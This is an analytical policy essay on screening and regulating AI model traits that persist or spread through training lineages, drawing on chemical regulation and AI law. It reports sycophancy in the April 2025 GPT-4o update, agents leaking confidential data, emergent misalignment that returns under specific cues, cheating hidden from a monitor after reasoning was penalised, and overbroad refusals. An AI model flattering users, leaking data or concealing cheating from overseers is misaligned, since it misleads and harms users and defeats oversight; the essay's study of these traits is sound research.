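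People became most attached to moderately warm models and less attached to the warmest. If sycophancy works in the same way, a single REACH-style cut-off would be misleading, since a model above it might do less harm than one below it. People may be put off by blatant flattery but mistake mild flattery for good judgement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o exposed a very large number of ChatGPT users to unusually strong sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous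 version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like improvements, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model. It has since said it will add such tests and treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

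A trial that measures approval is badly suited to catching sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to return to it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles, 55% chose the sycophantic one. This preference seems to have a limit, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Short trials can also overstate how much people will like a trait later. Kirk and colleagues' warm models were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

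About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, even a small effect could harm many people. Suppose that 1% of them asked about a personal conflict in a given week, and that a sycophantic answer led one in fifty of those to damage a relationship they would otherwise have repaired. The total would be

500,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 100,000 people.

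Only the first of these numbers is real. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the second, and nobody has measured the third, because the experiments recorded what people intended to do but did not track what later happened to their relationships. OpenAI also published no measurement of harm from the update.

An average also hides the people most at risk. The Red Book told assessors to consider groups that may be especially susceptible, such as the very young and people in poor health. Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide, but no ethical experiment could test that link directly. Evidence about the worst harms will therefore have to come from medical records, court cases and companies' own data.

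### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Everything so far is what the Red Book calls risk assessment. Deciding whether a more pleasant chatbot would justify 100,000 damaged relationships is risk management, which the Red Book assigned to regulators and said necessarily involves value judgements. OpenAI combined the two in April 2025, when it weighed a popular product against its testers' unease without having measured the trait they were uneasy about.

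Critics of the Red Book doubt that anyone can neatly separate risk assessment from political judgement. The political scientist Sheila Jasanoff argues that an assessment already contains such judgements about what counts as a cause and who is responsible. In *The Songlines of Risk* (1999), she adds that calling a problem a "risk" gives experts authority and excludes other people as inarticulate or incompetent. She favoured later American proposals that brought technical analysis and public deliberation back together.

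People with different politics make this complaint. Introducing a collection of essays from the Hoover Institution's press, Michael Gough wrote of scientists who pass off policy decisions as scientific ones. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom Bogen quotes in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, called the approach "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". He feared that demands for ever finer measurements would become a permanent excuse for doing nothing about obvious harms.

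The sycophancy experiments show how a finding of harm can depend on value judgements. Cheng and colleagues used the votes of a Reddit forum to decide who was in the wrong, and they acknowledge that this reflects one community's norms. Treating an unwillingness to apologise as harm is also a value judgement, and a poor one if the other person is abusive. With politically charged traits, the choice of standard could determine the result before anyone runs a test.

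Regulators still have to choose which effects count as harm if they stop using numbers, but their choices become harder to see. Whoever assesses a trait should therefore state which effect counts as harm, who chose it, and how the result would change under another reasonable choice. People who use the models should have a say in which effect counts.

### Lasting traits that people want

The comparison with pollutants is weakest when the lasting trait is good. Nobody wants DDT to build up in seals, but developers try hard to make models stay honest and keep refusing to help with crimes. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, good behaviour survived later training better than bad behaviour. A screen based only on persistence and amplification would flag this good behaviour as a problem.

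People value persistence in some chemicals. The internal 3M document that Cousins and colleagues quote calls stability "one of the most desirable properties" of fluorochemicals for many applications. But the same stability makes these chemicals a nuisance once they reach a river. An honest model, by contrast, is useful wherever people use it, and so are any honest successors.

Forethought argues for deliberately building in some lasting traits. It says that because today's choices may be hard to undo, developers should look for behaviours that would be good whether AI stays near its present level or far surpasses people, and whether it transforms the economy quickly or slowly. Its candidates are deep, consistent honesty and impartiality, meaning that the AI has no loyalty to a small group.

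Forethought doubts that the list is much longer. Many people would add corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. But a perfectly corrigible model would also obey someone trying to seize power, and Forethought thinks the best future may eventually need AI systems that act more independently. It acknowledges that this is disputed. That disagreement supports its more modest recommendation to prepare for changing important behaviours quickly. A developer could write an alternative set of guidelines in advance, build the training data and tests for it, and try it on a small model.

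This is also a reason to measure the persistence of traits that everyone currently likes. If opinions change, developers will need to know how hard those traits are to remove. Otherwise, they will want to know how easily further training could erase them.

A desirable trait can also become harmful if it grows too strong. Most people want a model to refuse to help with a burglary, but if its refusals extend to explaining how a lock works, it becomes less useful without becoming safer. A harm criterion therefore has to specify at what rate, and in which situations, a trait does damage, rather than just sort traits into good and bad.

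### Whether persistence alone is enough

Cousins and colleagues would regulate a sufficiently persistent chemical without waiting for evidence of harm. The verbal tic of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models is a useful test of whether the same rule makes sense for AI traits, because it lasted across several releases and seems harmless.

One argument for applying it is that nobody can list all the ways something might do harm. Cousins and colleagues point out that a persistent chemical will still be around when people release other chemicals it may interact with. A persistent trait will likewise appear in new circumstances. A habit of playful metaphor does little damage in a chat, but it could confuse someone reading medical instructions written by a later model. The goblins were also a symptom of a faulty reward, and a developer who dismissed them as harmless might have missed whatever else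 that reward was reinforcing.

The other argument is that lasting traits can be hard to reverse. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5. If a lasting trait turns out to be harmful, a developer may have to rebuild a dataset or retrain a model that other companies already depend on.

The main objection is that such a rule would flag nearly every trait. Cousins and colleagues can propose a strict rule for chemicals because, by their account, it would catch only a small subset of the organic chemicals on the market. Most of the others break down fairly quickly. There is no reason to expect the same of AI traits. Models have countless measurable tendencies, including correct spelling, frequent use of lists and ending replies with an offer of more help. Any of these can last as long as developers keep training on text that contains it. A regulator who had to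 investigate them all would have less time for harmful traits such as sycophancy.

Correcting a model is also usually much easier than removing a pollutant from the ocean. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o within five days of starting to release it. That was a fairly easy case, because OpenAI still had the old version and users noticed the problem almost at once, but a hidden preference could go unnoticed for years.

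Persistence alone seems too weak a reason to make a developer remove a trait, but it could justify lighter duties. A developer that knows of a lasting quirk could record it, keep the test that detects it (for the goblins, a count of the word), and repeat the test when the model is given a new kind of work.

Persistence is a stronger reason for concern when a company is about to release a model's weights. Before the release, the company can still retrain or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did. Afterwards it can't recall downloaded copies, so mistaking a harmful quirk for a harmless one is much harder to correct. It would be reasonable to search more thoroughly for lasting traits before such a release, even without evidence that any of them does harm.

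## Applying the criteria to four traits

A screen for traits could have five steps. The cut-offs in these steps are illustrative. No law, regulator or company uses them, and other reasonable cut-offs could give different results.

1. Name the trait and its test. The tester fixes the questions, the scoring rule, the comparison models and at least three system prompts, including an empty one and the one the developer used in training. The trait's rate is the highest that any of these prompts produces.
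2. Measure persistence. The tester trains ten generations, each on text from the one before, without trying to remove the trait, and calculates the half-life from generation one. A trait counts as persistent if its half-life is longer than five generations.
3. Measure amplification. The tester divides the trait's rate in a model by its rate in the teacher, or in the previous release if nobody knows the teacher. A trait counts as amplified if the factor is at least 2 and the increase is larger than the usual difference between repeated training runs.
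4. Look for spread. The tester takes a model that learned from another developer's outputs and compares it with a similar model that did not. A trait counts as spreading if training on those outputs at least doubles its rate.
5. Assess harm. The tester names an effect on people, states who chose it, and compares a model that has the trait with the same model without it. A trait counts as harmful if it leaves people measurably worse off at the strength they actually encounter.

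A trait with a half-life of five generations still has a quarter of its strength after ten, so it seems to last long enough to matter. The factor of 2 is just a round number. The condition about repeated runs has a precedent, since Roe and colleagues set their 15-point threshold for growth high enough to exceed the noise in their scoring.

### Results for the four traits

The table applies the screen to the owl preference that Vo and colleagues followed for ten generations, the goblin words that OpenAI traced, the sycophantic agreement that Blank and colleagues measured in Olmo 3, and the leaking of confidential information in Dixit's experiment. "Partly measured" means that the evidence uses a different comparison model, lacks proper controls, or covers only part of what the criterion requires.

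| | Owl preference | Goblin words | Sycophantic agreement | Leaking by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Answers to 20 questions that mention an owl | Uses of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers | Correct answers dropped when a user objects | Leaks in 1,000 runs of one scenario |
| Persistence | Measured: half-life of 6.4 generations (met) | Partly measured: lasted over several releases | Partly measured: survived one later training stage | Unknown: one training step only |
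| Amplification | Measured: 0.56 times the teacher's rate (not met) | Measured: 2.75 times the previous release (met) | Measured: 2.3 times the teacher's rate (met) | Partly measured: 5.3 times the rate before training, teacher's rate unknown |
| Spread | Partly measured: usually weak between model families | Unknown | Measured: from Alibaba's Qwen to Olmo (met) | Partly measured: from Google's Gemini to Meta's Llama |
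| Harm | Unknown | Unknown | Partly measured: effects on judgement, in other models | Partly measured: leaks in a simulation only |

Of the four traits, the owl preference matters least, but researchers know most about its persistence. It is easy to study because a program can count mentions of owls, whereas detecting a leak requires simulating a whole office. Nobody has trained even a second generation on the output of Dixit's leaking model.

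Sycophantic agreement has the best evidence of spread because Blank and colleagues could measure Olmo 3 before and after it trained on answers from Alibaba's models, using intermediate versions that the Allen Institute publishes. The evidence for leaking is weaker. Llama leaked more after training on Gemini's records, but the records may have created the tendency instead of passing it on. Dixit had instructed Gemini to include harmful actions, and did not report how often Gemini itself leaks in the same scenario.

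### How the verdicts change

The owl preference counts as persistent if the half-life cut-off is five generations, but not if it is ten. It also fails the five-generation cut-off if the calculation starts with the teacher, because the large loss at the first step shortens the half-life to 4.5 generations.

Even the starting figure of 6.4 generations is uncertain. It comes from the first and last students alone. Vo and colleagues also fitted a curve of constant proportional decline to all ten generations in each chain. For one chain, this raises the half-life from 5.4 generations to 9.6, with a margin of error from about 4.5 to 30. A regulator with a five-generation cut-off could not be confident that this chain exceeded it. More test questions would narrow the range, but a better formula would not.

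The amplification results are also close to the cut-off. If the required factor were 3, neither the goblin words nor sycophantic agreement would qualify. Changing the comparison model has a larger effect. Olmo 3 is 2.3 times as sycophantic as the teacher that wrote its preferred answers, but only 0.7 times as sycophantic as OLMo 2, the release it replaced. For leaking, the factor is 5.3 against the original Llama, 3.4 against a Llama trained on a public collection of tool-use examples, and 1.6 against one trained on records that Gemini wrote without any harmful instruction. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the harmful instruction, and its factor is below the cut-off.

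The system prompt can determine whether a trait appears in a test. With Qwen's default prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in 21% of answers, but with an empty prompt they never did. OpenAI's instruction against goblins in Codex could similarly mislead a tester, because a test of GPT-5.5 there would measure the effect of the instruction as well as the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, and a tester would need to use it.

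The largest disagreement comes from the rule for combining the criteria.

| Rule | Traits flagged |
|---|---|
| Researchers have measured all four criteria, and the trait meets them | None |
| The trait has not failed any criterion that researchers have measured | Goblin words, sycophantic agreement, leaking |
| Researchers have measured persistence, and the trait meets that criterion | Owl preference |
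| Evidence weighed as a whole | Sycophantic agreement, with leaking next in line for testing |

Requiring proof on every criterion would reward developers for not testing. A screen that ignored missing evidence would flag the goblin trait even though nobody has measured harm from it. On present evidence, a rule based on persistence alone would flag only the most harmless trait in the table.

Weighing the evidence as a whole, as REACH requires for chemicals, gives the most sensible result. Sycophantic agreement ranks first because it grew in a real training pipeline, came from another developer's models, and resembles behaviour that has affected people's judgement in experiments. Leaking deserves a test over several generations because a leak could do serious damage and the trait's persistence is unknown. A record and a word count would be enough for the goblins. This ranking depends on judgement,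 though, and a company with a stake in the outcome might weigh the same evidence differently.

### False alarms and missed traits

The silicone compound D4 met the Stockholm Convention's criteria, but in different places. It lasts in sediment, travels in air and harms animals in water. This weakens the case for regulating it, and the case for flagging sycophantic agreement has a similar weakness.

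Blank and colleagues measured the growth of sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, under a system prompt that told the model to give only a concise answer. The clearest effects on people were found in conversations with other models about personal conflicts. Sycophancy in these two settings may be two separate traits. Blank and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Preference optimisation more than doubled sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' tests, but in tests by Yang and colleagues it raised Olmo 3's social sycophancy, the form closest to the measured harm, by a factor of only 1.05.

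Sycophantic agreement can still do harm, as when a student abandons a correct answer because the model did. Its social form was also already very common in Olmo 3. But a regulator should measure persistence, amplification and harm at least once in the same setting, with the same model and kind of question. For the leaking trait, that would mean testing an agent with access to real categories of confidential data, in more scenarios than the one Dixit used.

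Scoring rules cause simpler false alarms. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for creatures that had become verbal tics, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A tester who counted every mention of an animal would have reported a tic the model did not have.

Missed traits are harder to notice. Vo and colleagues found no owl answers under the empty system prompt, but they asked each model only 20 questions, and zero out of 20 is compatible with a trait that appears on up to 16% of such questions. Their word search also missed a change in behaviour. In later generations, 12 of 360 answers expressed a preference for some other animal, compared with none of 960 from the original model, the teachers and other comparison models. The preference may have shifted to another species instead of disappearing.

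Testing groups of related traits would help with this. Zhao and Zhong found that the same clusters of related traits appeared across models and kinds of training data, even though the transfer of any single trait varied a lot. A tester looking for a preference for owls could also ask about other birds.

McLachlan's view that a missed chemical is worse than a false alarm applies to traits too, as long as a flag leads only to more testing. If a flag blocked a product, false alarms would do much more harm, and the cut-offs would need to be stricter.

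### Searching for traits nobody has named

All five steps begin with a named trait, so they can't find one that nobody has thought of. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding such traits, called STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles). It relies on the idea that a teacher's hidden trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while the skills needed differ from task to task.

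The method works as follows:

1. One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, such as continuing number lists, solving mathematics problems and summarising news.
2. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset.
3. For each copy, they subtract the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned ones. The result, called an update, is a long list of numbers that records what training changed.
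4. They average the updates. Changes that belong to only one task mostly cancel out.
5. They look for the direction of change that is most consistent across the updates, and test what it does to the model's behaviour.

The average alone is not enough because it also contains general skills, which usually change the model more than the trait does. STIFLE separates them by comparing how much each direction varies between datasets. If Δ̄ is the average update and *S* is a table of how the updates vary and covary around that average, the estimated trait direction is

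*û* = *S*<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄ ÷ |*S*<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄|.

Multiplying by *S*<sup>−1</sup> works roughly like dividing each part of the average by its variance. If the trait contributes 1 unit to the average update with a variance of 0.01, and a general skill contributes 5 units with a variance of 4, the skill outweighs the trait by 5 to 1 in the average. After the division, the trait has a weight of 100 and the skill 1.25, so the trait outweighs the skill by 80 to 1 in the estimate.

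Egan and colleagues prove that this method identifies the trait under three assumptions. The trait must push every update in the same direction, and more consistently than any skill does. The tasks must not require the trait, so that its strength does not rise and fall with a skill. The datasets must be varied enough for task-specific changes to cancel out. The proof also assumes that skills contribute at least as much to the average update as the trait does. If the trait contributed much more, the average alone would reveal it.

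Tests of the method used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine animal preferences and ten tasks. A system prompt gave the teacher its preference, and filters removed visible hints, such as the names "Lionel" and "Leo" from lists of human names written by a teacher with a preference for lions. The strength of transfer depended on the task and the animal. A preference for whales passed through news summaries almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

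For each task, the researchers calculated *û* from the other nine tasks, then removed that direction from the held-out task's update. This eliminated the animal preference with little or no loss of performance on the task, although they had no suitable performance measure for the coding task. Removing the direction worked even on a task that wasn't used to find it, which is good evidence that the direction represented something the tasks shared.

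A developer can remove a direction without learning what the trait is. To identify the trait, Egan and colleagues changed the model much further along the same line. At some settings it named its preferred animal even when asked for the capital of France, and at larger ones it produced nonsense. They treat this as amplification of the trait, but their formula reverses the trait's direction once the change goes beyond complete removal. They don't explain why a reversed preference for owls should make a model mention owls more. They also knew which animal to look for and counted how often its name appeared. A blind trial, in which someone has to identify the trait from the answers alone, would better test whether the method works on an unknown trait.

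Egan and colleagues call the method "a screening procedure". The method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait. A person then has to decide whether that direction changes the model's character or only its competence. They don't report how often the method gives false alarms on teachers with no unusual trait.

STIFLE can also miss traits. The paper argues that a trait which passes inconsistently is no great danger, because students will not reliably inherit it. That seems too optimistic, since a model that leaks information only when it handles medical records could do a lot of harm while behaving normally on nine tasks out of ten. The paper leaves such conditional traits for future work. All the experiments used one small model and LoRA, and the teacher and student shared a base model, so STIFLE is more useful to a developer checking its own lineage than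 to one that has bought data from another company.

### Training runs and time

Screening one teacher with STIFLE on ten tasks takes ten fine-tuning runs, or 50 with five random seeds per task. The owl experiment also took about 50 runs for its three main chains, two control chains and extra teachers, not counting side experiments. Vo and colleagues did all of it on a single rented graphics processor, but they do not report the hours or the cost.

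A fuller test might have three chains that start from a model with the trait and three that start from a similar model without it, each ten generations long. That comes to

6 × 10 = 60 runs,

plus any runs needed to create the starting models. A developer screening its own model for traits it already has would need no such extra runs. It could also use the same 60 models to test hundreds of traits, because asking each model more questions is cheap compared with training it.

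The waiting time is harder to reduce because each generation must finish before the next begins. The durations below are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Time per generation | Ten generations | Plausible setting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | under 2 days | Small model, six processors working in parallel |
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks | Large model, realistic fine-tuning and testing |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | Complete retraining at each step |

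Complete retraining would take too long, since companies would have replaced the model well before the test ended. A 20-week test is possible but would delay a release. The practical approach is probably to follow REACH and start with quick tests: STIFLE, a single generation of fine-tuning, and a search for related traits. Only traits found in those tests would be tested over ten generations, and a company could run that longer test after the release if it was willing to withdraw the model.

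Using less training data would also save money, but it could hide the trait. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* compared students of teachers with and without a trait at several dataset sizes, with 16 traits in each subject area, because a small sample may miss what a larger one reveals. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 preference pairs barely raised sycophancy.

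Using a small model in place of a large one saves much more. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about a tenth of the computing power of a 70-billion-parameter one for the same data. But it is doubtful whether the small model's results carry over to the large one, since results can change a great deal even when the model stays the same. Vo and colleagues repeated their first step with two larger LoRA set-ups. Both new teachers still mentioned owls in every answer, but their students did so in only 1.7% and 0% of answers. The filter had removed most of the new teachers' number lists because they contained owls, which left less data for the students. A tester who started with either set-up would have concluded that the preference does not pass on.

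Changing the model adds more uncertainty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. The sycophancy experiments used only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although larger models are often more sycophantic to begin with. Dixit used a 70-billion-parameter model, but no smaller one for comparison.

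Small models are therefore useful for finding which kinds of training data can strengthen a trait and for deciding what to test in a large model, but they cannot show that a large model is free of the trait. Chemical reviewers had the same difficulty with brominated dioxins: several committee members refused to accept data from similar chemicals in place of direct measurements.

### Fixes that hide a trait

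A developer that finds a harmful trait will try to remove it and then repeat the test. A good result may mean only that the trait no longer appears under the test's conditions.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers tried three remedies on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1:

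- mixing the bad examples with good ones;
- fine-tuning on good examples afterwards;
- inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable or wanted, so that the model does not learn it as its normal way of acting.

All three worked on the standard test questions. With mixed data, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. But when the researchers added a system prompt asking for answers formatted as Python code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Later fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations did not eliminate the problem.

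The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, the models learned from recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. After inoculation prompting, even a system prompt that meant the opposite of the training prompt could set off the bad behaviour if the wording was similar.

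The remedies were still worth using, because they often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. But a developer who relies on the standard test may wrongly believe the trait has gone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced the model's talk of cheating by 61%, but the share of cheating that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

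A related problem in chemical regulation is regrettable substitution, in which a manufacturer replaces a restricted chemical with a close relative that does similar harm. Some makers of "BPA-free" plastics replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S, which can also imitate the hormone oestrogen. A test for bisphenol A doesn't detect the substitute, so it misses people's continued exposure to that kind of harm. Regulators can respond by assessing the whole family of chemicals together.

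For traits, the equivalent is to repeat the test with related traits and with cues from the original training data. For instance, a developer that trained a model to stop leaking confidential information should also check whether the model misuses such information in other ways, and should include scenarios that resemble the records from which it learned to leak. The developer should also keep the old version of the model, so that testers can confirm that the new questions reveal the trait in that version.

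## Thresholds in AI law and proposals, and what a trait screen would add

Most numerical thresholds in AI law are based on the computing power used to build a model or the size of its developer. Models and companies above them face extra duties. These thresholds can cover a model with no worrying traits and miss one that has inherited a harmful trait.

The table covers the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and two American bills. One is the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The other is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

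| Rule or bill | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Computing power used in training |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Commercial reach |
| EU guideline on modified models | Over one third of the original model's training operations | Size of the modification |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier model | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Computing power, including later fine-tuning |
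| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Size of the company |
| FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Harm from a single incident |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Computing power used in training |

### The European Union's AI Act

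The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but would still use it as a first filter, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts.

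According to the Act's recitals, the count includes the computing power used to generate synthetic data for the model. It does not include the power used to train the teacher model that generated the data. A student model with a count of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore stay below the threshold, even if it had acquired many traits from a teacher with a count a hundred times as high.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the numbers of business and individual users. The list does not include the number of other models that learn from a model. A model with few users could therefore look unimportant by these criteria even if dozens of others learned from it.

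A separate 2025 guideline covers companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Training takes roughly the same number of operations per token, so a company modifying a model like Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, would have to train it on about 2 trillion more to reach that threshold. The students in the owl experiment learned from at most 30,000 lists of numbers, which even at 100 tokens a list is 3 million tokens, less than 1/600,000 of the threshold. The guideline makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a model's capabilities, but a company can change a model's traits with far less training.

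Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating model lineages. It addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants, continues to learn after it goes on sale, its developers must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible.

This duty would cover a hiring system that learns from its own rankings, but not the spread of the word "goblin" through OpenAI's models. ChatGPT is not a high-risk system in ordinary use, and the word spread from one released model to the next, not within one system that kept learning. The article also sets no level at which a feedback loop becomes unacceptable. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built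 into products such as medical devices.

### Disclosure, marking and incident reports

A trait screen requires a record of which models generated training data for which others. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data, but they do not have to name the model that generated it.

The EU's rule is more useful because it creates a legal record of one step in a lineage. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on a Commission template. The template has a section for synthetic data that they generated or had others generate for them, where they name the general-purpose models on the market that produced the data. The record does not cover the teacher's own teachers or identify the models that generated pages a developer scraped from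 the web.

Even a complete list of teachers would not show which answers the developer used as preferred and which as rejected. Swapping the two almost eliminated sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments, but a summary that named both of Olmo 3's Qwen teachers would be the same with or without the swap.

The AI Act also requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. California has a marking law too, but it does not cover text. Reliable marks would help developers filter web data and measure how much of it came from models. But a mark does not have to show which model wrote a page or what traits that model had, and rewriting the text can remove it.

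Incident reports could show which traits do harm in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists California, New York and Illinois as states that require frontier developers to file them. A California report must give the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but it need not name the models whose outputs were used to train the model involved. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from the report alone which other models might have the same trait.

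### Bills before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious federal proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and any that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

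The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from one sponsor's office, says the bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and let states adopt stronger rules. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and a developer may release several generations of models in that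 time.

As far as these accounts show, none of the three targets inherited traits, but the SAFE AI Act could most easily cover them. Under it, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to restrict automated AI research. Training data written by other models is also an input, so the same words could arguably support a limit on reusing the outputs of a model with a harmful trait.

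The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have been harder to apply, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires the harm to arise from a single incident. Sycophancy could damage 100,000 relationships, each in a separate conversation, without meeting that definition. A leaking trait would meet it more easily, if one leak led to a large enough theft.

The bill does name one kind of behaviour in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that some of the bill's incident triggers do not require any harm. But deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. A positive result in a trait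 screen would therefore not be an incident.

The U.S. Senate text of the Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test large models for "scheming behaviors" and self-replication, among other things, report the results and recommend standards based on them. A trait screen might cover both behaviours. The department would be testing individual models, so to find out whether a behaviour was inherited, it would also have to test their predecessors.

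### Registries, risk limits, company-based rules and access to clean data

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose in *AI Model Registries* a national database in which developers must register a frontier model before deploying it. Each entry would include the model's size, computing power and test results, and the amount, type and provenance of its training data. They argue that governments now rely on what developers volunteer, and cannot enforce rules on models they cannot identify. The precedents they cite include REACH and an American database that gives each medical device a unique identifier so that regulators can track it throughout its life.

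If provenance records listed teacher models, someone who found a harmful trait in one model could look up others with the same teacher. The proposed registry might still omit many of these models. To keep the burden low, McKernon and colleagues would include only models more capable than those of 2024, and would let developers keep full entries for only the most capable members of a model family. Qwen3-0.6B would probably not qualify, yet it generated the rejected answers that helped make Olmo 3 sycophantic.

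Secrecy is a larger obstacle, because a company's choice of teacher models is commercially valuable and may show that it broke another company's terms of use. McKernon and colleagues would keep entries confidential and fine companies a percentage of their turnover for failing to comply. That would encourage companies to report honestly the teachers they know they used, but they still couldn't provide records they never kept.

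A registry contains no rule for deciding how much of a trait is too much. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a risk threshold, which sets the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours. They would then use the risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, which defines what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. They recommend using both because people care about risk, but capabilities are easier to test.

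The same method could set a cut-off for a trait. Suppose that 5 million people a week ask a chatbot about a personal conflict, as in the earlier illustration, and that one sycophantic answer in 50 damages a relationship. If a regulator would accept at most 10,000 damaged relationships a week, the highest acceptable rate of sycophantic answers is

10,000 ÷ (5,000,000 × 0.02) = 0.10,

or 10%. But if only one sycophantic answer in 500 does damage, the same calculation gives 100%, which is no limit at all. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Koessler and colleagues make the same objection to their own idea, since estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. They would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. For traits, the calculation is useful mainly because it shows which number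 researchers need to measure.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful models instead of setting a threshold for each model. A company might fall under the rules once its yearly spending on AI research passed a certain amount. The law could then cover its activities as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms and guards against sabotage. They point out that insurance and finance regulators already supervise companies this way because risky products change quickly.

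They also raise a problem about lineage. Suppose a covered model helps discover a better design, and the developer uses that design to build a model that needs too little computing power to be covered. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model should be covered because of its ancestry, and whether the models it helps design should be covered too. A rule based on the company avoids these questions as long as the whole lineage stays inside one company.

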